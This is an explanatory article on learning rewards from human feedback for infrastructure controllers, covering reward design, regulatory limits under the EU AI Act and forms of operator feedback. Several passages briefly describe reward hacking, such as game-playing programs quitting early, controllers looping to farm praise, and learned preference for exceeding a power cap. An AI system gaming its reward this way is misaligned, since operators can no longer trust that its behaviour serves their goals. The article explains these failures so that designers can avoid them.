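# Human feedback and preference learning for reinforcement-learning controllers: meeting operator goals and regulatory limits

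## The controller, the operator and the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Engineers apply it to equipment that needs frequent small decisions, such as how much power a mobile-phone mast transmits, how hard a building's cooling runs, which lines of a power grid carry the load, or which road gets the green light. A program that has learned to make such decisions is a controller. The operator is the person responsible for how the system runs.

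The reward is a number, and an engineer usually writes the formula for calculating it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces or supplements that formula with people's judgements of what the controller did. For example, an operator might compare two stretches of recorded behaviour and pick the better one, and a learning program then uses many such choices to work out what to reward. Researchers developed the technique on games and simulated robots, and it is now best known for training the large language models behind chatbots. It is harder to apply to physical infrastructure, because operators have some goals that they struggle to write down and regulators set limits that operators may not trade off against other goals.

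### The control loop

At every step the controller goes through the same cycle.

1. It reads the state: the measurements that describe the system at that moment, such as demand, temperatures or power flows.
2. Its policy, the learned rule that maps a state to an action, selects the next action: a power level, a valve position, a switch.
3. The system responds. Its next state depends on the action and also on things outside the controller's reach, like the weather or the number of people making calls.
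4. The reward formula turns the outcome into a single number.
5. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with good consequences become more likely. Then the cycle starts again.

Some actions pay off late. A building that cools its rooms before the afternoon heat spends energy now to save it later, and a controller that looked only at the next reward would never do this. So the controller maximises the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less. From step $t$ the return is

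$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of learned control in mobile networks, state the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over everything that chance may bring.

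How far ahead a discount factor looks depends on the length of a time step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a controller that acts every five minutes takes 12 steps in an hour, so a reward one hour away keeps $0.99^{12}$, or about 89%, of its value. A controller that acts every second takes 3,600 steps in that hour, and the same reward is worth practically nothing. Keeping about 70% of its value would require $\gamma = 0.9999$. An operator who reviews an hour of service cares about the whole hour, but a controller that acts every second with $\gamma = 0.99$ is in effect optimising only the next few minutes.

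The Markov decision process, the textbook model for reinforcement learning, assumes that the current state and action contain everything relevant to predicting the next state. Real controllers seldom have that much information. Lu and colleagues point out that in mobile networks, measurements reach the controller after sampling, averaging and transport delays, so it acts on partial and slightly old data.

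### Four settings and how often they act

Mobile networks have the fastest controllers. Open RAN, a radio network architecture in which control programs from different suppliers plug into standard interfaces, sorts those programs by speed. According to Lu and colleagues, control loops that take between 10 milliseconds and one second move users between cells and divide up radio resources. Slower loops handle planning and guide the faster ones. Researchers have also proposed controllers that act in under 10 milliseconds to schedule transmissions or aim beams, but the specifications do not yet include them.

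Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) note in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* that temperature and carbon dioxide in buildings change slowly enough to leave several minutes between control actions. The office controller in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) acts every five minutes. Its measurements include the temperature in each of seven zones, the number of people present and whether they are sitting, standing or walking.

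*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated power-grid tasks designed with grid operators, also uses five-minute steps. The controller has to keep the grid running for 30 days, which takes 8,640 decisions. It can reroute power by changing connections inside substations, or it can change the output of power plants and wind or solar farms, which costs money. In the larger grids, a single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations.

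A traffic-signal controller chooses which approach to a junction gets a green light, usually based on queue lengths. Each green has to last long enough for drivers to react and pedestrians to cross, so the controller makes its decisions some seconds apart.

These intervals determine how people can take part. A grid operator could in principle review each proposed action before it took effect. With a radio cell that changes its settings a hundred times a second, people can only judge segments (recorded stretches of behaviour) afterwards.

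### What a hand-written reward leaves out

Most written rewards add up several measures, each multiplied by a weight that fixes how much it counts. In *RL2Grid* the formula is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The first term rewards the controller for every step in which the grid stays up. The second falls as line flows approach and exceed capacity, and the third penalizes changes to power plants' output and energy lost in transmission. The Greek letters are the weights.

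This formula is sensible, but it has no term for wear. Marchesini and colleagues treat changing connections as virtually free because it takes only a remote command, but they add that engineers still debate how often a component can safely switch without degrading. In place of a wear term, the simulator limits how often the controller may act on the same line.

Reward functions for building control also have gaps. The reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) has two terms, power use and temperature. The temperature penalty is zero between 20 and 26 °C, rises linearly outside that range, and is summed over eight zones. Humidity and air movement also affect comfort, but the testbed had no sensors for them, so a humid room at 25 °C gets the same temperature penalty as a dry one.

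Better sensors would fix that, but not the problem with summing the deviations across rooms. The sum gives one bedroom that is four degrees too cold the same penalty as four rooms that are each one degree too cold, though most people living in the house would consider one worse than the other. The flat stretch in the middle also causes trouble. Inside the band, extra warmth adds no reward, but heating uses energy, so on a winter day the best-scoring temperature is no higher than 20 °C, the coldest the band allows.

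A learning algorithm searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, so it can exploit gaps between the reward and the operator's goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes game-playing programs that left a game early to avoid losing points, and others that kept collecting intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal.

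*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a field trial in a real house, where the learned controller used 20.9% less heat-pump energy than a constant thermostat setting (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%). The energy figure alone does not show that the controller also kept the house cooler, especially in its first weeks of adaptation, or that there were three reports of discomfort. Starting the controller safely was difficult, and there were mismatches between its model and the real house, so a better reward might not have prevented the complaints.

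A simple written reward can work well when firm rules cover everything else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments from 2022 on the cooling systems of two facilities, in which the reward was minus the energy that the plant consumed in each five-minute step. Over about three months per site, the controller saved 13% at a mixed-use building and 9% at a university campus. The reward did not include comfort. The controller only recommended settings to the existing equipment, and it handed control back to the building's standard program whenever it had no safe action left.

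That leaves the operator's goals that can be neither measured nor written as firm rules, and the weights on the reward terms. Lu and colleagues report that which reward terms are chosen, and how they are weighted, can substantially change what a radio controller learns to do. An operator who had to state in advance how many kilowatt-hours a faster connection is worth would probably have to guess.

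### How people came to supply the reward

People have supplied rewards to learning programs since at least 2001, when Isbell and colleagues described Cobot, a software character in an online text world that learned from its users' rewards. Thomaz and Breazeal later combined a trainer's rewards with those that a task already provided. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, removed the written reward. Their trainers watched a program play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval; the program fitted a model to those signals and then chose the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while rival learning programs cleared five at most. Human training made early learning faster, but the best of those rivals eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after thousands of games. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents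 via Human Reinforcement*, showed in two domains that lay users could train a program this way. Kaufmann and colleagues date the next step to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours instead of numerical scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, then applied the idea to deep neural networks. Their controllers learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from people's comparisons of short clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the controller did, and training a backflip took about an hour of human time.

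Human feedback was later used to train language models, which are the subject of Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The 2017 experiments are closer to infrastructure control, though still quite different from it. Contractors compared clips lasting one or two seconds and typically took three to five seconds per pair. It is easy to see a simulated robot fall over, but an operator can't watch an hour of mobile-phone service and has to judge it from figures.

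### The running example

In an invented network, one controller divides power and bandwidth between a town centre and its outskirts every second. Operators judge one-hour segments, each containing 3,600 actions, using the average speed in each area and the electricity the network used. Three segments will recur throughout.

| Segment | Town centre (Mbit/s) | Outskirts (Mbit/s) | Total speed (Mbit/s) | Energy (kWh) |
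|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 70 | 8 |
| B | 40 | 25 | 65 | 10 |
| C | 55 | 12 | 67 | 6 |

The network also has a licence, which caps its average transmit power over each hour. The energy column cannot show whether a segment kept to the cap, because it also includes electricity for cooling and computing. Since the cap applies to the hourly average, the controller may let transmit power exceed that level for some seconds if it keeps power low enough in others. Its state therefore has to include the transmit power already used in the hour.

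Suppose the engineer chooses the obvious reward, total speed. A ranks first with 70, then C with 67 and B with 65. An operator may well prefer B to A. At 10 Mbit/s, a household on the outskirts may struggle when several people stream video at once, while few people in the centre would notice a drop from 60 to 40.

The engineer might suspect that the reward is missing a term for energy use, and subtract $w$ points for every kilowatt-hour. Segment A then scores $70 - 8w$, B scores $65 - 10w$ and C scores $67 - 6w$. Once $w$ exceeds 1.5, C scores higher than A. B stays last for any $w$ because it has the lowest total speed and uses the most energy. Tuning $w$ cannot produce the operator's ranking, because the operator cares about how the network splits its speed between the two areas and the formula has no term for the split.

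The engineer could instead use a formula that counts each Mbit/s on the outskirts more heavily than one in the centre. If energy is ignored, any factor above 4/3 would put B ahead of A. The network's measurements cannot determine whether the factor should be, say, 1.4 or 3, but the operator's choice of B over A at least rules out factors of 4/3 or less on this simple formula.

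## Sorting requirements into limits, scores and questions for operators

In the radio example, operators can decide how much speed on the outskirts should count, but the licence fixes the cap on transmit power. If an engineer puts both into one reward formula, a large enough gain in speed will make it worthwhile for the controller to exceed the cap. The engineer therefore has to list the requirements before collecting any feedback and decide whether each one is a limit, a score or a question for operators.

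### Three questions for each requirement

The list draws on the law, the licence, contracts, equipment ratings, company policy and the habits of the people on shift. In mobile networks, Lu and colleagues count speed, delay, reliability, energy use and service-level agreements (contracts that promise customers a certain quality) among the competing demands. For each item the engineer asks:

1. Is it binding? Laws and licences bind the company however much it would gain by ignoring them. Contracts do too, until the parties change them. An industry target binds nobody unless a regulator or a contract adopts it.
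2. Can the controller measure it at the moment of action? A figure that arrives in a monthly report cannot guide a decision that the controller makes this second.
3. Would competent people disagree about it? Two experienced operators may both want lower energy use and still disagree about how much speed to give up for it.

A binding, measurable requirement becomes a limit. The engineer writes a function that measures any breach and keeps it separate from the reward. A measurable goal that is undisputed but not binding becomes a reward term. Any other requirement becomes a question for operators.

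The question for operators depends on why a requirement needs their input. If the requirement is a matter of priority, operators say which result they prefer. If it is a binding rule but the sensors cannot detect whether it applies, operators supply the missing fact, and their preferences are irrelevant.

### Rules from grids, radio networks and buildings

The grid tasks in *RL2Grid* show how engineers turn such rules into numbers. Two requirements there have a threshold of zero: supply must meet demand, and no part of the grid may split off from the rest. The cost at time $t$ is

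$$C(t) = L_t + I_t$$

where $L_t$ is 1 if generation falls short of demand and $I_t$ is 1 if part of the grid has become isolated. Otherwise each is 0.

Overloaded lines have a budget instead. At each step, Marchesini and colleagues count the lines carrying more than their thermal limit (the flow above which a line overheats) and add the lines that the simulator has disconnected to prevent damage. The total over the whole run must stay below a threshold. The simulator disconnects a line after more than two overloaded steps (ten minutes). The paper notes that operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, so tolerating some overloads is laxer than real practice. These are also engineering limits in a simulation, whereas a utility would take its own from its grid code and equipment ratings, including the permitted voltage range, which neither of the benchmark's two sets of constraints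 covers.

Some binding rules are simple to state but take a lot of computing to check. For example, grid operators must ensure that the system can survive the failure of any single component. The largest grids in *RL2Grid* have 186 lines and 62 generators, so there are at least 248 possible failures. Checking 50 possible actions against each of these would take 12,400 simulations every five minutes. The benchmark instead disconnects lines at random, and Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future versions test every failure or select those most likely to make the controller fail.

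Designers can also easily mistake a habit for a rule. In normal conditions, grid operators prefer to keep the original connections between lines and substations. Marchesini and colleagues coded this preference as a fixed procedure that restored one substation per step once every line was below 95% of its capacity. They compared it with doing nothing below 95%. On the smallest grid, doing nothing kept the power on for longer with all three learning algorithms. On the three larger grids, restoring the connections did better every time, although no controller there lasted a third of the month. Since the habit helps on some grids and not on others, it belongs with the questions for operators.

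The Next Generation Mobile Networks alliance, a group led by mobile operators, has a fairness target for radio networks that limits how unequal users' speeds may be. The alliance drew a reference line, and at any given speed, the share of users who are slower must stay below it. *SCAR* (Comșa, Shah and colleagues, 2025) trained controllers to meet this target in simulated networks for vehicles. Coding the target meant choosing how quickly old measurements fade from each user's average speed, and how far an allocation may exceed the requirement before it counts as too fair and wastes capacity. The paper also checked only users between the 30% and 70% points of the speed distribution, which leaves out the slowest 30%, the users a fairness rule would seem meant to protect.

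The best controller stayed in the acceptable range 97.76% of the time, which is a good result for a target, though it may have been too fair for some of the remaining time. If the range were a legal cap, being outside it 2.24% of the time would mean about 32 minutes of violations a day.

Ventilation rules can be similarly hard to check. Suppose a building standard sets a minimum flow of outdoor air per person. A sensor in the duct can measure the flow, but the controller also needs to know how many people are in the room. If it can't count them, the engineer can assume the room is full, which wastes energy on quiet days but keeps the air supply at or above the minimum. The engineer has to ask the people in the room whether it feels stuffy or draughty at that flow.

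### The running example, sorted

The table sorts the requirements of the invented radio network. Its emergency rule is an invented licence condition.

| Requirement | Binding? | Measurable when the controller acts? | Would competent people disagree? | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep average transmit power under the hourly cap | Yes | Yes, with a running total | No | Limit |
| Keep radio exposure below the legal level wherever the public can go | Yes | Indirectly, by calculation from power and antenna direction | No | Limit on the calculated value |
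| Give priority to an area where there is an emergency | Yes | No, until somebody reports it | Rarely | Operators report the emergency, then a limit applies |
| Use less electricity | No | Yes | No, if service stays the same | Reward term |
| Deliver more total speed | No | Yes | No, if nobody loses | Reward term |
| Divide speed properly between centre and outskirts | No | The speeds are, the right division is not | Yes | Operators compare segments |
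| Decide how much speed a kilowatt-hour is worth | No | No | Yes | Operators compare segments |
| Avoid changes in speed that annoy users | No | Partly | Yes | Operators mark the bad moments |

The emergency rule is clear but hard to code. A flood and the end of a football match can both produce a sudden surge of calls, so the controller cannot determine from traffic alone whether the rule applies. The simplest solution is a switch in the control room. When an operator declares an emergency and selects the area, the program reserves a fixed share of capacity there. The operator decides whether there is an emergency, but not whether the area should get priority.

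The power cap also needs some work before it is usable as a limit. Suppose it is 100 W on average over each clock hour, and the network needs at least 80 W to keep every area connected. The hour then has a budget of $100 \times 60 = 6{,}000$ watt-minutes. If $U_t$ is the amount used after $t$ minutes, the controller must always satisfy

$$U_t + 80\,(60 - t) \le 6{,}000$$

so that it can afford the minimum power for the rest of the hour. A controller that runs at 110 W reaches this boundary after 40 minutes, when it has used 4,400 watt-minutes and has exactly 80 W left for each of the remaining 20. If it carries on at 110 W for one more minute, it will have to break the cap or drop coverage. A program that checked the average only at the end of the hour would find the breach too late to prevent it.

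### Rules about the AI itself

The power cap would also apply if a technician set the transmitters by hand. Other rules apply only because a learned program makes the decisions. In Europe the main one is the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A controller can stay within every network limit and still break the Act, for example because nobody can oversee it properly, or comply with the Act and still exceed a network limit.

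Infrastructure controllers can count as high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These uses are listed because a failure may endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity (*Recital 55*). A separate route covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

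Much therefore depends on the definition of a safety component, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that serves only to optimise performance, save effort or make a service more efficient does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Labelling a controller an "energy optimiser" is not enough to exclude it, because its failure might still black out a district.

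The European Commission's help page *Critical Infrastructure* classifies AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not a traffic analysis tool that triggers no changes itself. It also excludes electricity demand forecasting and AI that optimises a digital network and adapts it to customers' needs. The radio controller in the running example would probably be excluded too, unless its failure could cut people off from emergency services.

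Grid controllers are harder to classify. In the Commission's examples, one system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk because it supports decisions on load distribution, stability and shutdown, while a very similar system is not because a human operator checks its findings. A controller that switches substations itself affects the grid more directly than either, so its developers would be wise to assume it is high-risk. However, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the category as narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once.

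These examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft dates from May 2026, two months before the new definition.

The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The dates are now:

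- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, such as a traffic-signal controller;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through the product route.

Systems in service before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Retraining a controller on new operator feedback might count as a significant change, so a company that plans to keep retraining should get legal advice before relying on the exemption.

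For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively during use. The European Commission's page *Article 14* explains that people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state, which for infrastructure seldom means switching the equipment off. A radio controller that shut down its transmitters would cut off emergency calls, so the stop button should hand control to a simpler program with fixed settings. If a controller acts too fast for people to override individual actions, operators need to be able to override its settings for a period or suspend it.

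The Act also affects the feedback, because high-risk systems that learn from data must use training, validation and test data that meet its quality criteria. Operators' comparisons would very likely count as training data once a reward model learns from them. Companies must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their AI systems, whatever the systems' risk level. The European Union's amendment softened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. People who judge a controller's behaviour would benefit from such training even if the law did not require it.

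### Why an operator's preference cannot waive a legal duty

A company owes its legal duties to other people. The power cap protects neighbouring networks from interference, and an exposure limit protects people who walk past the mast. Operators therefore cannot release the company from these duties, even if everyone on the shift agrees.

This matters because an operator may prefer a segment without knowing that it breaches a limit. Suppose segment B reached 25 Mbit/s on the outskirts by exceeding the power cap. An operator who sees only speeds and energy will still choose B over A. A reward model that learns from many such choices will favour high transmit power, and a penalty for breaches may not be large enough to outweigh that preference. The engineer should check every segment against the limits before showing it, and record any breach as a cost. The choice of B is still useful evidence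 of how the operator would like to divide the speed, as long as the limit applies separately from the reward.

Operators can still comment on limits, for example by asking for a safety margin below the cap or pointing out that the code is stricter than the rule it implements. If they think the rule itself is wrong, the company can ask the regulator to change it, but the old limit applies until the regulator does. Some rules contain exceptions, such as for emergencies. The code should include these exceptions and record who invokes them. Article 14 gives people power over the controller, but an operator who overrides it and sets the transmitters above the cap still breaks the licence.

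## Choosing the form of feedback

For questions that go to operators, the engineer must still choose the form of the answer. An operator can score an action, mark moments in a recording, pick the better of two segments, nudge the controller in some direction, replace its action, or state weights directly. Each form produces different data, and learning from it requires an assumption about what the operator meant.

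*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers on human feedback. It builds on a framework by Jeon and colleagues that treats every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The program looks for a reward that would make that choice sensible. In a comparison the options are the two segments, and in an override they are the actions that the person could have taken instead. If the engineer specifies the wrong options, the program will infer the wrong reward from accurate data. For example, an occupant whose only control is an on/off switch may turn the heating on because they want one more degree, and a program that assumes they had finer control could overestimate how much heat they want.

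### Scores

The program records each score with the state and the controller's action. Scoring takes little effort, and people can often judge how well a task is done even if they could not do it themselves.

A controller that treats scores as the reward and maximises their sum can easily learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose an operator gives +1 whenever the controller moves radio capacity to the outskirts, and nothing when it moves the capacity back. The controller can then keep collecting points by moving capacity back and forth. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) cites earlier research that often found such loops.

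TAMER, the method that Knox and Stone tried on Tetris, avoids the loops because it never adds scores up over time. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe its rule in two steps. The program first fits a model $\hat H$ that predicts the person's signal for each state $s$ and action $a$. If the person has given $n$ signals, $h_1$ to $h_n$, the program chooses the model with the smallest total error $E$:

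$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl(h_k - \hat H(s_k, a_k)\bigr)^2$$

It then takes the action with the highest predicted signal in the current state:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s, a')$$

The second step is greedy, meaning that it ignores everything after the next action. This is reasonable only if the trainer's scores already account for later effects. A trainer who understands why a building should be cooled before the afternoon heat will give early cooling a high score, and TAMER will repeat it. If the trainer scores only the current energy reading, TAMER will learn not to cool early.

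COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced, treats the score as an advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the controller takes action $a$ and then carries on with its current policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if it follows that policy from the start. The advantage is therefore positive when an action is better than what the controller usually does. COACH uses the person's signal $f$ to adjust the policy directly:

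$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta$ holds the policy's adjustable numbers, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The fraction gives the direction to change $\theta$ to make action $a$ more likely in state $s$. Praise moves the policy in that direction, criticism moves it the opposite way, and a signal of zero leaves it unchanged.

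### What happens when praise fades

Suppose a slower controller in the invented radio network decides once an evening how much capacity to move to the outskirts: none, a little or a lot. The operator values these options at 2, 5 and 8 points, respectively.

At first the controller always chooses "none", so when it tries "a little", the operator gives it feedback of $5 - 2 = +3$. Once it consistently chooses "a little", trying "a lot" gets $8 - 5 = +3$. As the controller chooses "a lot" more often, the operator comes to expect it, and the feedback falls to +2 and then +1.

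This feedback suits COACH. Each signal makes "a lot" more likely, in smaller and smaller steps, and the praise stops when the controller has nothing left to learn. If the controller later returns to "a little", it receives $5 - 8 = -3$ for the action that earlier earned +3.

A simple version of TAMER keeps an average score for each action. The average for "a little" is 3. After signals of +3 and +2, the average for "a lot" is 2.5, so TAMER goes back to "a little", although the operator prefers "a lot" and has never criticised it. The operator then has to criticise "a little" and start praising "a lot" again.

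MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same failure on a small wheeled robot. They taught TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once for staying, and it then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the predicted score for staying below the score for driving.

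Their other experiment tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's habits. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares, rating each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise). In the first two runs, some participants saw the dog cross the forbidden squares, others saw it take a safe detour, and the rest saw it take the best route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. Participants who had seen the dog cross the forbidden squares gave the first step of that run an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the detour and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route.

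These results contradict TAMER's assumption, but the experiment made the dog's habits unusually obvious. Participants were told beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" and watched examples. An operator who sees a few segments a week may not know what the controller usually does, in which case the operator's score is not a reliable estimate of the advantage.

In the robot trials, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. This is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and knew which training strategies COACH could use.

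COACH also ignores the discount factor, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. If a trainer scores only the immediate result of each step, COACH gives distant results as much weight as near ones and can settle on a worse policy. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step $t$ of a run by $\gamma^t$. They prove that it converges whether the trainer's signals are immediate rewards, right-or-wrong verdicts or advantages. The proof requires a consistent trainer and guarantees only a policy that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best one.

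Whichever rule the engineer picks, operators may score inconsistently. An operator who gives segment B a 7 on Monday may give it a 5 on Friday after a week of good service, and two operators may use different parts of the scale. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Pilarski and colleagues (2011) that used scores directly as rewards. The program learned useful behaviour from consistent scores and worse behaviour from inconsistent ones.

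### Critiques

Sometimes a controller performs well for most of an hour but badly for two minutes. A single score for the hour would hide this, so the operator goes through the recording and marks the bad moments. The program stores each marked state and action with a "right" or "wrong" label.

Griffith and colleagues worked out a simple way to use such marks in 2013. Their method, Advise, assumes that each mark is correct with some probability $C$. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" marks for an action in a given state, the probability that the action is good is

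$$P_c = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$, two "right" marks and no "wrong" ones give $0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04)$, or about 94%. An unmarked action stays at 50%. Advise multiplies these values by the probabilities the controller has learned from its ordinary reward, then rescales the products to add to one. If the controller would have chosen the marked action 30% of the time and an unmarked alternative 70% of the time, it now chooses the marked action about 45% of the time.

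A critique takes more of the operator's attention than a score because the operator has to find the right moment to mark. In the radio example, the controller may have made its mistake several minutes before the drop in speed that users noticed, by using too much of its hourly power budget. An operator who marks the visible drop would then be blaming an action that was the best available by that point. Advise also treats marks as independent, so if an operator repeats the same misunderstanding five times, it will assign a probability close to 1 to a false conclusion.

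Asking for a reason helps with both problems. A reason such as "never cut the outskirts during the evening peak" applies to every evening, not only the marked one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) studies six forms of feedback, including a similar one that attaches a reward to a description of states and actions instead of a single recorded moment. The engineer still has to translate the operator's words into measurements, for example by defining "evening peak".

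### Comparisons

In a comparison, the program records two segments and which one the operator chose. It assumes that the operator is more likely to choose the segment with the higher total reward. Operators don't use a rating scale, so a generous operator and a strict one can give the same answer. Zhang and colleagues note that comparisons need fewer answers than action-by-action scores, but that watching and comparing two segments may take more time and thought.

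*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can rule out more of the possible rewards than corrections or demonstrations can. A correction compares the controller's behaviour with an improved version from the same starting point, while a comparison can pair any two segments of behaviour. The proof concerns the total information each form of feedback could provide, so one correction may still be more informative than one comparison.

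This freedom is harder to use in practice. If the operator compares a quiet Tuesday with the night of a football match, they may prefer the Tuesday because fewer people were making calls. The engineer can prevent this by pairing segments with similar demand, but that removes some of the variety that the theoretical advantage depends on.

A choice alone also does not show the operator's reason for it. An operator who picks B over A may care about the outskirts or may dislike very high speeds in the centre. Early in training, both segments may be so poor that the choice provides little information.

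### Directional corrections

An operator often knows that the controller should use less power but not how much less. A directional correction records the direction of the change without its size, along with the situation and the controller's planned action.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use such corrections to teach a robot a safety limit. Their robot runs on model predictive control, in which a program plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. It knows its task but not the limit, which has the form

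$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r(\xi) \le 0$$

where $\xi$ is a plan, the $\phi$ terms are features of the plan chosen by the engineer, and the $r$ values of $\theta$ are unknown. Learning proceeds by elimination:

1. The program starts with a wide range of possible values for $\theta$ and plans with one near the middle.
2. A person who dislikes the robot's motion pushes it in some direction.
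3. The program assumes that the push leads, on average, towards a better balance of task and safety, and that the robot had not yet crossed the limit.
4. It discards every $\theta$ that conflicts with these assumptions and plans with a value near the middle of the remaining range.

Each correction removes at least $1/r$ of the volume of remaining possibilities, where $r$ is the number of unknown values. With two unknown values, that is at least half. With 20, it may be only 5%, so halving the volume could take 14 corrections. If no value in the original range fits, the method's choices drift to the edge of the range, so the problem can be detected.

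Ignoring the size of corrections reduced the number needed. On a simulated pendulum, with a program supplying the corrections, the method needed about 12 on average, while a rival method that also used their size needed about 240.

Xie and colleagues then recruited 15 university students for two simulated games. In one, a drone had to fly through a gate, and in the other, a robot arm had to reach through a slot. Each person made ten attempts per game, and an attempt failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the person gave up. In both games 89.3% of attempts succeeded, after about 16 corrections on average. With a real arm that had to pour water while moving, 84.0% of attempts succeeded, after about seven corrections.

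Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. Once a mistaken push has ruled out the true limit, later corrections cannot restore it. The drone also learned only the top edge of the gate, because all its targets lay above the gate and it never approached the bottom edge. Similarly, an operator who corrects a radio controller only in the evening could teach it a limit that is wrong at other times. Engineers should not use this method for the licensed power cap, because they already know its value. It would be more useful for learning the safety margin that operators like to keep below the cap.

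### Overrides

Unlike the other forms of feedback, overrides are part of normal operation, so collecting them takes no extra time. For example, an occupant may turn on the heating because the room is cold. The program records the state, the controller's action and the occupant's replacement, and treats the replacement as the better action in that state.

Liang, Say and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, simulated a controller that learns from occupants' overrides. Every 15 minutes it switches a home's heating or cooling on or off. The study combined 30 days of recorded occupancy from a real home with weather and electricity prices from Melbourne, using 23 days for training and seven for testing. No real person overrode anything. A program did so with probability

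$$p = \min\left(\left(\frac{T - 22}{3}\right)^2,\; p_{\max}\right)$$

whenever someone was at home and the controller's action would not bring the temperature $T$ closer to 22 °C. The cap $p_{\max}$ represents how readily occupants respond when they are very uncomfortable.

The controller minimises a total cost with a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$C = \beta\, C_{\text{discomfort}} + (1-\beta)\, C_{\text{energy}}$$

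Energy cost is the electricity used times its price. When an override occurs, the discomfort cost is the sum of the overrides in the preceding four hours, with recent ones weighted most heavily. This discourages repeated overrides, but under the formula as written, the first override after four hours without one adds no discomfort cost. The controller only misses the bonus, a small reward for each step in which someone is at home and does not override. When no one is home, neither the discomfort cost nor the bonus applies.

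While people were at home, the temperature was more than three degrees from 22 °C for 10.24% of the time with the learned controller and 3.13% with a simple controller that kept to 22 °C whenever anyone was in. The average distance from 22 °C was 1.82 degrees with the learned controller and 0.49 with the simple one. Liang and colleagues report significantly lower energy costs with comfort maintained or improved, but these temperatures do not support the claim about comfort. However, the averages include settings of $\beta$ that gave discomfort little weight, so a setting that gave it more weight might do better.

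### Why silence is not approval

The bonus for silence is a risky part of this design. If the room is at 24 °C and the controller takes the wrong action, the formula gives a 44% chance of an override. In the other 56% of cases, the controller receives the bonus even though the room is two degrees too warm.

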